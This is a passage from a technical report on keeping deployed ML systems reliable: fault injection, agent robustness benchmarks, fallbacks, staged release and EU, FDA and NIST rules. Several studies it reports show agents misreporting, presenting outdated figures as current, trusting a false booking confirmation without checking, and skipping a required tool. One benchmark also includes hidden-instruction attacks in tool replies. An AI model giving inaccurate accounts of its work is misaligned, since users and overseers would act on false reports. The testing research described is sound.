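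Leest and colleagues introduced faults into real data sets and compared the estimates with the model's true performance. For a music service's model that predicts which customers will leave, with some inputs missing, the average error in the estimated F1 score (on a scale of 100) was:

| What the estimate assumed | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 11.2 |
| Only the population changed | 9.9 |
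| Only the data were damaged | 15.7 |
| Both changed | 6.8 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, but for a loan data set with missing inputs, assuming no change gave the best F1 estimate.

A twelve-week simulation with the music service's data shows how this could help engineers set priorities. The simulation included five faults, and the labels arrived 37 days late. In week 6, many customer profiles failed to load, but repairing this would have helped little. A changed code for payment types affected the model much more. In week 12, replacing out-of-date listening records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the customers who were about to leave.

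In week 8, however, the model's performance dropped sharply and the method missed it. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Like other reweighting methods, it can't reproduce a concept shift or represent kinds of customer that the old data do not contain.

The method can copy only the faults that engineers have identified. In most of the experiments, the researchers specified which faults were present. When they left some out, the estimates became less accurate. An operator would also need logs that record, for example, whether a profile loaded or how old a stored value was.

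### What a small random sample adds

A few labels can distinguish world A from world B, which no number of unlabelled payments could do. If the bank checks 33 random payments, it will find no mistakes in world A, but in world B, where the model is wrong on 9% of payments, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Real models make some mistakes even when they work well, so the bank has to compare error rates. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting a rise from 2% to 9% takes about 160 checked payments from before the change and 160 from after it. At five checks a day, the second group takes about a month to collect. The bank will have the first group to compare it with only if it was already checking payments before the change.

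The operator can also use the sample to test the assumptions behind the other methods. If the model's confidence implies 95% accuracy but the model gets only 80% of the checked cases right, confidence is no longer a reliable guide to accuracy. The operator can learn this without knowing what kind of shift occurred. A small sample will still miss small drops in accuracy and faults that affect few cases.

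The sample has to include the cases on which the system acted. The bank can ask cardholders whether some blocked payments were legitimate, but a hospital can't find out what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. To estimate that, it would need a hold-out group, and withholding a treatment that probably works may be unethical.

Checking also can't reveal an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A reviewer can grade a chatbot's answer the same day, but nobody can know today whether a new three-year loan will be repaid. A missed first instalment is an early sign of default, though some borrowers who miss one will still repay in full.

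## Fault injection: what deliberate failures reveal and what they miss

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults under controlled conditions to see how a system responds. Monitoring and random checks can reveal a fault only after it has occurred in live use, but with fault injection an operator can learn in an afternoon what happens when a data feed breaks.

### The steps of an experiment

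Suppose the bank wants to know whether its fraud screening copes when terminals send no location.

1. It chooses the fault, which is to remove the location from 30% of payments.
2. It chooses the place. The bank removes the location from the terminal's message, before any software has processed it. If it changed the model's input instead, the experiment would skip the software that turns a missing location into a zero.
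3. It chooses the workload, here 10,000 past payments that include 200 known frauds.
4. It runs the system on these payments twice, once without the fault and once with it.
5. It applies a rule that it wrote down beforehand. The system copes if it catches at most four fewer frauds with the fault than without it, and if an alarm reaches an engineer within an hour.

If the system catches 160 frauds without the fault and 142 with it, and no alarm goes off, it fails on both counts. The bank also knows that the missing locations caused the 18 extra misses, because nothing else differed between the two runs. Monitoring rarely isolates a cause this clearly, since many things change at once in live data. After a repair, the bank can repeat the experiment with exactly the same fault.

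Jung and colleagues ran experiments of this kind when they damaged hospital records to see what validation would catch. The same steps work for servers, chips and agents.

### From hardware tests to live services

Early fault-injection tools imitated hardware faults by changing the contents of processors and memory, according to a short history in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Later tools interrupted file operations and network messages to test software that runs across many machines. Researchers still use the earlier approach when they inject bit flips into language-model training.

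Netflix applied the method to live services. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam et al., 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours. Because the program could shut down any server, Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive losing one. Chaos engineering is the broader practice of experimenting on a live system to build confidence that it can withstand such disturbances. Experimenters first define a steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. Netflix uses the number of video streams started each second.

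*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on Netflix's bookmarks service, which stores where each viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, viewers should still be able to watch, although they may have to find their place again. The software randomly picks 1% of users as an experimental group and another 1% as a control group, and sends each group to its own small set of servers. It then makes every call to the bookmarks service fail for the experimental group and compares how many streams start in each group.

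Such an experiment can harm real customers, so Netflix limits it. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and stop automatically if too many customers have trouble. Concurrent experiments together may affect at most 5% of traffic in any region.

Netflix's engineers argue that a test environment never reproduces everything in the live one. Many others seem more cautious about experimenting in production. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review of chaos engineering practice, found fewer sources on experiments in production than on defining a steady state or a hypothesis.

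Netflix's platform injects only errors and delays, and it mainly measures whether people can watch something. This suits a video service, but an AI system can fail even when every part responds on time. If a recommendation model began to suggest worse films, most viewers would still start a stream, so this measure might not detect the failure.

### Broken tools and larger models

Tool calls are a convenient place to inject faults into an agent, because a program between the agent and the tool can delay, block or change a reply without altering either. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can also inject faults into calls to the language model and messages between agents. The software marks each injected fault in the record of the run, so a developer can trace its effects.

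*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o in 1,280 runs across 20 tasks, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight. A program checked whether the calendar or booking system ended in the right state. In the runs with faults, 15% to 20% of tool calls went wrong.

In Gupta's tests, simple ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%). More elaborate Reflexion agents, which also review their own mistakes, recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* also reports that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable. But Gupta's tests included so few faults that chance alone would produce a gap as large as this about one time in eight.

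Gupta also injected one type of fault at a time. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs with rate limits (refusals after too many requests). Each type had 80 runs, so the difference is four runs. The study's most prominent result, a drop in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the instructions, not from tool faults.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) chose their faults more carefully in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting tools to agents. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP projects on GitHub and had a language model sort the reported failures by type and duration. They then set the injector to choose faults in the same proportions: 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed content, and 10% late or missing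 replies.

Two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and the about six times larger gpt-oss-120b, each attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks, with three repetitions. Every combination ran without the injection software, with the software passing everything through unchanged, and with faults, for 1,350 runs in total. The pass-through runs confirmed that the software itself did not disturb the agents. Faults cut the average task-completion score, as judged by another language model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

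The larger model did not handle faults better than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, and kept no larger share of its fault-free score. The results are uncertain enough that model size could still have a moderate effect in either direction. The two models also scored almost the same without faults, so they differed little in capability on this test.

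About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, meaning the tool kept failing, and each task relied on a single MCP server. Some runs may have had no other way to get the information. The low scores therefore partly reflect how much the tasks depended on the broken tool.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with nine models, 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Across the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on tasks without faults, but a rate of recovery from faults only 4.9 points higher. The six models also differ in age and training, so size may not be the cause.

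Zhu and colleagues' results depended much more on the type of fault. Among faults that a retry would have fixed, the nine models recovered from 81% of explicit errors but only about 28% of plausible wrong values, even when the instructions warned that tools might fail. Averaged over temporary and permanent faults, the gap was 37 percentage points. The best models now available are newer than these nine and may do better.

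### Changing one reply and keeping the rest

A language model can act differently each time it runs, so a difference between two runs may not come from the injected fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces this problem by recording every tool reply in a normal run and then replaying the run with one reply changed. If the agent then makes a call that is not in the recording, the real tool answers it. A developer can then add a safeguard and repeat the run with the same fault.

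The collection has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and five agents each passed between 77 and 105 of them. A third of the scenarios are attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's reply. Of the other 80, the agents each passed between 39 and 68. They passed 92% of the scenarios in which a tool timed out, returned an error, denied permission or renamed a field, but 48% of those in which the data were out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty.

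In one scenario, the task is to give the current population of India. The altered reply gives 1.21 billion, the figure from the 2011 census, instead of 1.43 billion. The reply included the year, but three of the five agents presented the old number as current.

Mazumder and Lia then added safeguards to the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B. With automatic retries, it passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three. It still passed only three or four of the scenarios with out-of-date data, whatever they tried, because a retry returns the same old value. With all the safeguards on at once, it passed only six of the timeout scenarios, so safeguards that work separately can interfere with each other.

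### Messages between agents

Zhou and colleagues tested teams of agents on 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, discussion forums, programming and office work. In each team, a worker agent gathered evidence and passed it to the agents that checked it and made decisions. The researchers removed, delayed or altered one message per run.

Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Some of these tasks would have failed anyway, so the researchers also looked only at tasks that the same team had completed without a fault. When the agents worked in a single chain, about 97% of these tasks failed after a fault was injected. In a second layout, which also sent the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent, the share fell to between 37% and 62%, depending on the model.

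Switching from the chain or a similar supervised layout to the one with the extra path rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. But the extra path helped only when the fault occurred after the worker had gathered its evidence. If the original request was lost, there was nothing to send along either path.

Missing content was the hardest fault to notice. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 76.2% for messages that arrived with part of their content missing.

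Zhou and colleagues also tested a safeguard that rejects incomplete evidence and fetches it again. In the single chain, all 18 runs succeeded when the fault hit only the first delivery, and none did when it hit the repeated delivery too. An experiment that injects a fault only once can therefore make a recovery procedure look much more effective than it would be against a lasting fault.

### What counts as recovery

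The percentages in these studies can't be compared directly, because each has its own rule for deciding whether an agent coped.

| Study | The agent copes if |
|---|---|
| Gupta | The task ends in the correct state |
| Iannillo and colleagues | It keeps most of its fault-free score |
| Mazumder and Lia | It meets a rule for that fault, such as admitting a timeout |
| Zhou and colleagues | The task succeeds, in some tasks with the expected evidence |
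| Zhu and colleagues | It retries, finds another route or sensibly gives up |

If a payment tool stops working permanently and the agent tells the customer that it could not pay, Mazumder and Lia would count this as a pass. Zhu and colleagues would count it as recovery if no other tool could make the payment. Gupta would count it as a failure because the invoice is still unpaid.

Two scoring methods can disagree within one study. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 15 of 120 scenarios under Mazumder and Lia's fixed rules, but a language model judge labelled 55% of the runs as treating faulty data as correct. Mazumder and Lia regard the 55% as an upper bound because the judge may apply the label too often.

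A final score can also hide what happened during a run. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, every run with a fault succeeded, yet in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. In the MCP study, an agent that was supposed to use a unit-conversion tool calculated every answer from memory. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. Such a run doesn't show how the agent copes with a broken tool.

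The timing of a correction also matters. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) made an airline's booking tool report success without changing the booking. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had seen evidence against the report before relying on it in only 17 of these. The evidence appeared later in another 27 and never appeared in the remaining 57, because the agent did not look up the booking again.

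GPT-5.6 Luna checked the booking before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and was misled once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never checked and was misled in all 30. Agents had dropped the false claim by the end of 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late. Scoring only an agent's last statement would count these as recoveries, although a customer might already have acted on the false claim.

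### Recovery code and dead alarms

Fault injection is especially useful for testing parts of a system that seldom run, such as timeouts and fallbacks. Basiri and colleagues give this as a main reason for building Netflix's platform. Their earlier paper cites a study that attributed 92% of catastrophic system failures to incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. At Netflix, for example, a cache once stored a temporary error from a service and returned it to later requests.

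*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) applies the same idea within individual Java programs, testing their error-handling code in a control phase and an experimental phase. Xu injected crashes into agents and found that a safeguard against paying twice did not show the agent whether the first payment had gone through. Cloudflare could have found the weakness behind its November 2025 outage by giving a test copy of its proxy a feature file with 201 entries, one more than the limit.

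Alarms also seldom run, and a broken alarm looks the same as a working one when there is no fault. The surest way to find a broken alarm is to cause the fault it should detect, which is how Wu discovered the 67 checks that tested nothing.

An injected fault has to go through the whole alarm chain. A test message sent straight to the engineer's phone proves only that the phone works. When a real fault occurs, one program must record the measurement, another must compare it with a threshold, and a third must send the alert. The phone must then receive the alert, and the engineer must recognise what it means. If each of these five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the alarm succeeds only 77% of the time (0.95^5).

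A few successful tests are also weak evidence. By the formula used for a clean test record, an alarm that goes off in all ten trials could still miss up to about 26% of such faults. The bank should also repeat the test after every change to the alarm or the data it reads.

The software in the MCP study tags each altered reply so that logging programs can distinguish injected faults from real ones. Such a tag is useful to the bank, which must keep damaged test records out of its training data. But if the monitoring program ignores everything tagged, the experiment no longer tests the alarm.

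### How the mix of faults changes the score

The share of injected faults that a system handles depends on which faults the testers choose:

share handled = sum over fault types *k* of (share of faults that are of type *k*) × (share of type *k* that the system handles)

Suppose a system handles 99% of timeouts and 40% of out-of-date values. Timeouts are easy to inject, so the testers make them 95% of the test faults, but in live use the two faults are equally common.

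| | In the test | In live use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A and B | 95% and 5% | 50% and 50% |
| Calculation | 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 | 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.40 |
| Faults handled | about 96% | about 70% |
| Faults not handled, per 1,000 | 40 | 305 |

The system is the same in both columns, but it fails nearly eight times as often in live use as the test suggests. If the testers report results for each fault type separately, the bank can weight them by its own share of each type and get 70% without a new experiment. That figure would be imprecise because only 50 of the 1,000 injected faults were of type B, which gives the 40% a margin of error of about 14 points and the 70% one of about 7.

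Testers can draw faults from incident records instead of guessing the shares. Netflix looks at past outages when it chooses what to inject, and the MCP study took its proportions from reported failures. *IBIR* (2020) used individual bug reports to decide where and how to damage a program so that the injected faults resembled real ones. Choosing faults from such records is much better than choosing whatever is easiest to inject.

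Incident records still leave out faults that nobody noticed, including many of the plausible wrong values that agents handle worst. Iannillo and colleagues add that GitHub reports are skewed towards persistent faults that developers can reproduce, and that their figures measure how common each fault is among reports, not how often tools fail in use. Records also become outdated, because a new tool or model can bring new faults and repairs make some old ones rarer.

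A realistic list of faults does not guarantee that they will occur in realistic proportions during an experiment. In the MCP study, temporary and intermittent faults made up almost 9% of the list but only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred. A permanent fault recurred at every later call, while an intermittent one often ended before it affected any call. No faults occurred in 12% of the runs that were meant to have them, in some cases because the agent made no tool call. Excluding these runs increases the drop in the average score from 60% to 67%.

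### Realism, combinations and slow decay

An injected fault can have the same name as a real one but behave differently. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares ways of injecting faults into the cloud software OpenStack, explains that realism depends on where a fault sits, what triggers it and how the program then fails. A fixed catalogue of faults makes experiments repeatable but may miss faults that depend on their context. The MCP study, for instance, imitated small mistakes by replacing random characters. An agent that notices a garbled price may still accept last week's price, so catching garbled prices is little evidence that it would catch outdated ones. Similarly, image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted their robustness to natural ones.

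Testers can't inject a fault they haven't imagined, but they can sometimes inject its effect. Chaos Monkey removes a server without anyone having to know why it might fail. Many bad software updates and overloaded machines appear to the rest of the system as errors or delays, so one experiment that injects those effects covers many unknown causes. This works less well for wrong answers, because a service can return a wrong price in far more ways than it can return an error, and an agent may notice only some of them.

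Testing combinations of faults requires many more scenarios than testing each fault alone. The 12 fault types in AgentCheck form 66 pairs, so ten scenarios per pair would mean 660 scenarios, compared with 120 for single faults. Mazumder and Lia inject only one fault at a time. Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier tools that search more selectively. One explores combinations of failed file and network operations, and the other identifies which dependencies a correct result needs and injects faults there.

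Some combinations of faults are harmful even though the system handles each fault separately. Suppose the bank backs up its address database every night. If the backups stop, nothing happens, because the software reads the main database. If the main database fails, the software switches to last night's copy and works normally. The system therefore passes experiments that inject either fault alone. But if the main database fails three months after the backups stop, the fraud model receives three-month-old addresses.

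Slow decay is hard to reproduce in an hour-long experiment. If the bank replaced 10% of its customers' addresses with old ones, an alarm that compares each week with the week before would go off at once. In reality, perhaps 0.2% of the addresses go out of date each week, and the same alarm would stay silent for the 50 weeks it takes to reach 10%. To test the alarm fairly, the bank would have to replay a year of stored data week by week, with the addresses ageing at their natural pace.

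## Fallbacks, staged release and legal duties

Testing doesn't catch every fault, so designers also have to decide what a live system should do when something unforeseen goes wrong. A fallback is a backup mode that takes over when the normal one fails. It can limit the harm even if nobody knows the cause, but something has to trigger it, and most triggers respond only to visible failures.

### Returning to the last good version

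Operators usually return to an earlier version when errors rise or quality falls soon after an update, as Microsoft's engineers did in some severe incidents. This is fast because they don't have to find the fault first.

A rollback has to restore all the connected parts together. Suppose the bank's old model scored fraud from 0 to 100 and the bank blocked payments above 80, while the new model scores from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8. If an engineer restores the old model but keeps the new threshold of 0.8, the bank blocks nearly every payment.

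Rolling back to an old version also removes any security fixes made since, and the old model was not trained on the newest kinds of fraud. If the fault built up slowly, there may be no good version to return to, since last week's address file is hardly better than this week's. A rollback also cannot undo payments an agent has already made.

### Cutting off a failing service

Suppose the bank screens 200 payments a second and looks up each customer's address in a separate service. The service normally replies in 0.05 seconds, so about ten payments are waiting at any moment (200 × 0.05). If the service stops replying and the screening program waits ten seconds before abandoning each lookup, about 2,000 payments will be waiting, and the program may run out of memory and crash too.

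A circuit breaker is software that prevents this by counting failed calls. If half of the last 100 calls failed, for example, it stops calling the service and reports a failure immediately. After 30 seconds it lets one test call through and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds.

A breaker that counts errors and delays does nothing if the service promptly returns old addresses. A breaker that is too sensitive can cut off a working service, for instance when a single faulty terminal sends enough malformed requests to trip it for every customer.

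### Simpler rules and default answers

When the model or one of its inputs is unavailable, the bank can use a simple rule, such as approving payments below $50 and asking for a PIN for the rest. The simplest rules are to approve everything (failing open) or block everything (failing closed).

Suppose an outage affects 100,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Each fraud costs $500 and each wrongly blocked payment costs $2. Approving everything (failing open) costs $50,000, while blocking everything costs about $200,000. Failing open is cheaper unless thieves notice the outage and push the share of fraud above about 0.4%.

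A default value does more damage when it looks like a real answer, as Cloudflare's bot score of zero did. A separate "no score" value lets the next program detect that the score is missing and apply its own rule.

A robustness guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, gives the example of a carefully designed system that ranks employees for promotion. The system lists employees whose records are incomplete so that staff can fill the gaps. It also produces an alternative ranking, using estimates of the missing information based on colleagues with complete records. These estimates could be unfair if records are incomplete for a reason, such as a recent transfer. Because the second ranking is separate, a manager can at least see how much depends on the estimates.

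A fallback can also stay on for weeks without anyone noticing. If the model catches 80% of fraud, the simple rule catches 40%, and the rule handles 10% of payments, the overall share of fraud caught falls only to 76%. The bank would notice much sooner if it counted the payments handled by the rule.

### Declining to answer

A system can abstain from deciding when its confidence is low, an input is missing or a case lies outside the range it was built for. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. If it abstains on the 100 applications it is least confident about, and these include 30 of the mistakes, it gets 20 of the remaining 900 wrong, and its error rate falls to 2.2%.

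Declining may affect some groups much more than others. If 50 of the applicants are recent immigrants with short credit histories, and 40 of them are among the 100, then 80% of the immigrants get no decision, compared with 6% of everyone else. Declining also doesn't prevent mistakes made with high confidence, such as those caused by an old address.

### Handing over to a person

A system often passes a case to a person when it declines to decide or when the decision is too important to automate. This works as long as the cases arrive more slowly than people can handle them.

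Suppose the bank's reviewers can check 200 payments an hour and normally receive 150. A broken data feed raises the number they receive to 600 an hour for two hours, which leaves 800 payments waiting. After the repair, the backlog shrinks by only 50 payments an hour, so clearing it takes another 16 hours. The reviewers may also start approving payments without checking them properly. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar surge during the San Francisco blackout.

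The system therefore needs a rule for when nobody responds to an alert. AESIA recommends that the system alert the people responsible and shut down automatically if they don't respond within a period considered safe. However, shutting down can also cause harm, since a stopped driverless car can block an ambulance.

### Why backups fail together

If two systems are each down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). But suppose a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects both at once. With *p* as the share of time each system is down and *β* as the share of failures with a shared cause:

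both down ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%

Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause, so adding a third system that is exposed to the same cause hardly helps.

| Arrangement | Share of time all are down | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems, independent failures | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two systems, a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| Three systems, a tenth of failures shared | 0.100% | 8.8 |
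| Two systems, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.059% | 5.2 |

Operators seldom know *β*, but they can look for what the main system and the backup share. If the bank's simple rule uses the same distance as the model, it can't serve as a backup when the location is missing. Two data centres that each run at 60% of capacity also depend on each other, because if one fails, the other has to handle 120% of its capacity.

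Redundant sites can also share software updates. In AESIA's example of a system that detects false police reports, several data centres run the system so that a failure at one site doesn't stop the service. A release tool tests each new version and, if it passes, distributes it across the infrastructure. The extra sites protect the service against a fire at one of them, but a fault that the tests miss can reach them all.

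Different AI providers can share a dependency too. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 disrupted both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok also overlapped on 3 September 2026, but this is not evidence of a shared dependency, because public information had not confirmed a common cause when Xinhua published *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

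A backup may also be broken before anyone needs it. If it breaks on average once every 1,000 days and the bank tests it every 100 days, a break goes unnoticed for about 50 days. The backup is therefore unavailable about 5% of the time. Daily tests would reduce this to about 0.05%.

### Staged release and urgent updates

Staged release keeps an update from becoming a shared cause of failure. Operators send the change to a small share of traffic first and widen it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service answers a million requests an hour, a bad update makes 5% of its answers wrong, and engineers need half an hour to notice. Releasing the update to all traffic at once would produce 25,000 wrong answers in that time, compared with 250 if it went to 1% of traffic first.

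A small stage can miss rare or slow faults. Half an hour at 1% covers 5,000 requests, so a fault that affects one request in 100,000 has about a 5% chance of appearing. A half-hour stage would probably also have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

Waiting does harm when the update is urgent, as Cloudflare's bot-detection files were. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 an hour wherever the new file has not arrived, and one file in 1,000 causes a $5 million outage if released everywhere at once. The table assumes the first stage always catches a bad file.

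| Release plan | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of a bad file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere at once | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% for five minutes, then 10% for five minutes | $1,600 | $50 | about $1,600 |
| 1%, 10% and 50% for two hours each | $48,000 | $50 | about $48,000 |

With these numbers, a short staged release is better than a slow one or none. Cloudflare's automated test detected the November 2025 crash quickly enough that a five-minute stage would probably have caught it, but that stage might have missed the zero scores in the older proxy unless someone had also compared the scores before and after.

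Operators can also run a new version in shadow mode, where it receives copies of real requests but nobody uses its answers. This exposes crashes and strange outputs without harming users, but it can't show how people would react to the answers.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for high-risk systems. These include systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A bank's loan-scoring model would normally count as high-risk, but its fraud model probably would not, because the credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

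The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly through interaction with people and other systems. This covers many integration failures. A separate paragraph deals with attacks.

Article 15 allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require a particular design or set a maximum failure rate. It requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle but does not mention distribution shift. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. AESIA advises treating periodically retrained systems the same way.

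None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For Annex I products, the Commission can limit Article 15 where other EU safety law gives equal protection.

*Article 72* requires providers, the companies that put high-risk systems on the market, to set up and document a system for monitoring them after sale, in proportion to the risks. Providers must also actively collect and analyse data on performance. The article doesn't mention faults or distribution shift. The recital on post-market monitoring adds that, where relevant, providers should analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems, devices and software.

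The postponement does not cover Article 72, which has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The article probably has little practical effect for now, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

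### Pre-agreed changes to medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. If every retraining required a new review, companies would have a reason to leave an ageing model in use. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan that lists the changes a company intends to make, explains how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has authorised a device with such a plan, the company doesn't need a new submission for each listed change.

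Suppose a company wants to retrain a sepsis model every year. Its plan could require that each new version catch at least as many cases as the old one in every age group, and that staff restore the old version if daily alerts rise by 30%. Adding a new type of input would be outside the plan and might need a new submission.

These plans are optional and the guidance only gives recommendations, but it does address distribution shift. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), update procedures should include monitoring in real use for patient harm, drift and changes in performance for particular groups, with triggers, a schedule and rollback plans. Rolling back helps more with a bad update than with a shift, because if the patients have changed, as they did during COVID-19, the old version will be used on the same new patients.

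The FDA is still working out its approach to medical devices that use generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper that asked for views on topics including monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### NIST's work and evidence of compliance

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets no requirements. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists detecting drift as a challenge and divides monitoring into six categories, including whether a system still works as intended and whether its infrastructure provides consistent service.

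Participants said they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. Some were also unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly, so even a correct alarm may not trigger a fallback. Human checks may also fail to keep up with rapid releases.

The table compares what the documents name and suggests evidence that would support a claim of compliance.

| Document | Names faults? | Names shift? | Useful evidence |
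|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Yes | No | Stated accuracy, results for each type of fault, records of tested backups |
| Article 72 | No | No | A monitoring plan, performance data, records of alarms and responses |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Harm to patients, not technical faults | Yes | Test results for each change, monitoring records, a rehearsed rollback |
| NIST report | Discusses them, but sets no duty | Discusses it, but sets no duty | None required |

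A checklist by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also titled *Article 15*, covers whether a company has documented its system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has reports of robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. Yes-or-no answers can confirm that a test took place, but not that the simulated faults resembled real ones. An auditor could learn more by asking which components the main system and its backup share, and when staff last switched to the backup under full load.
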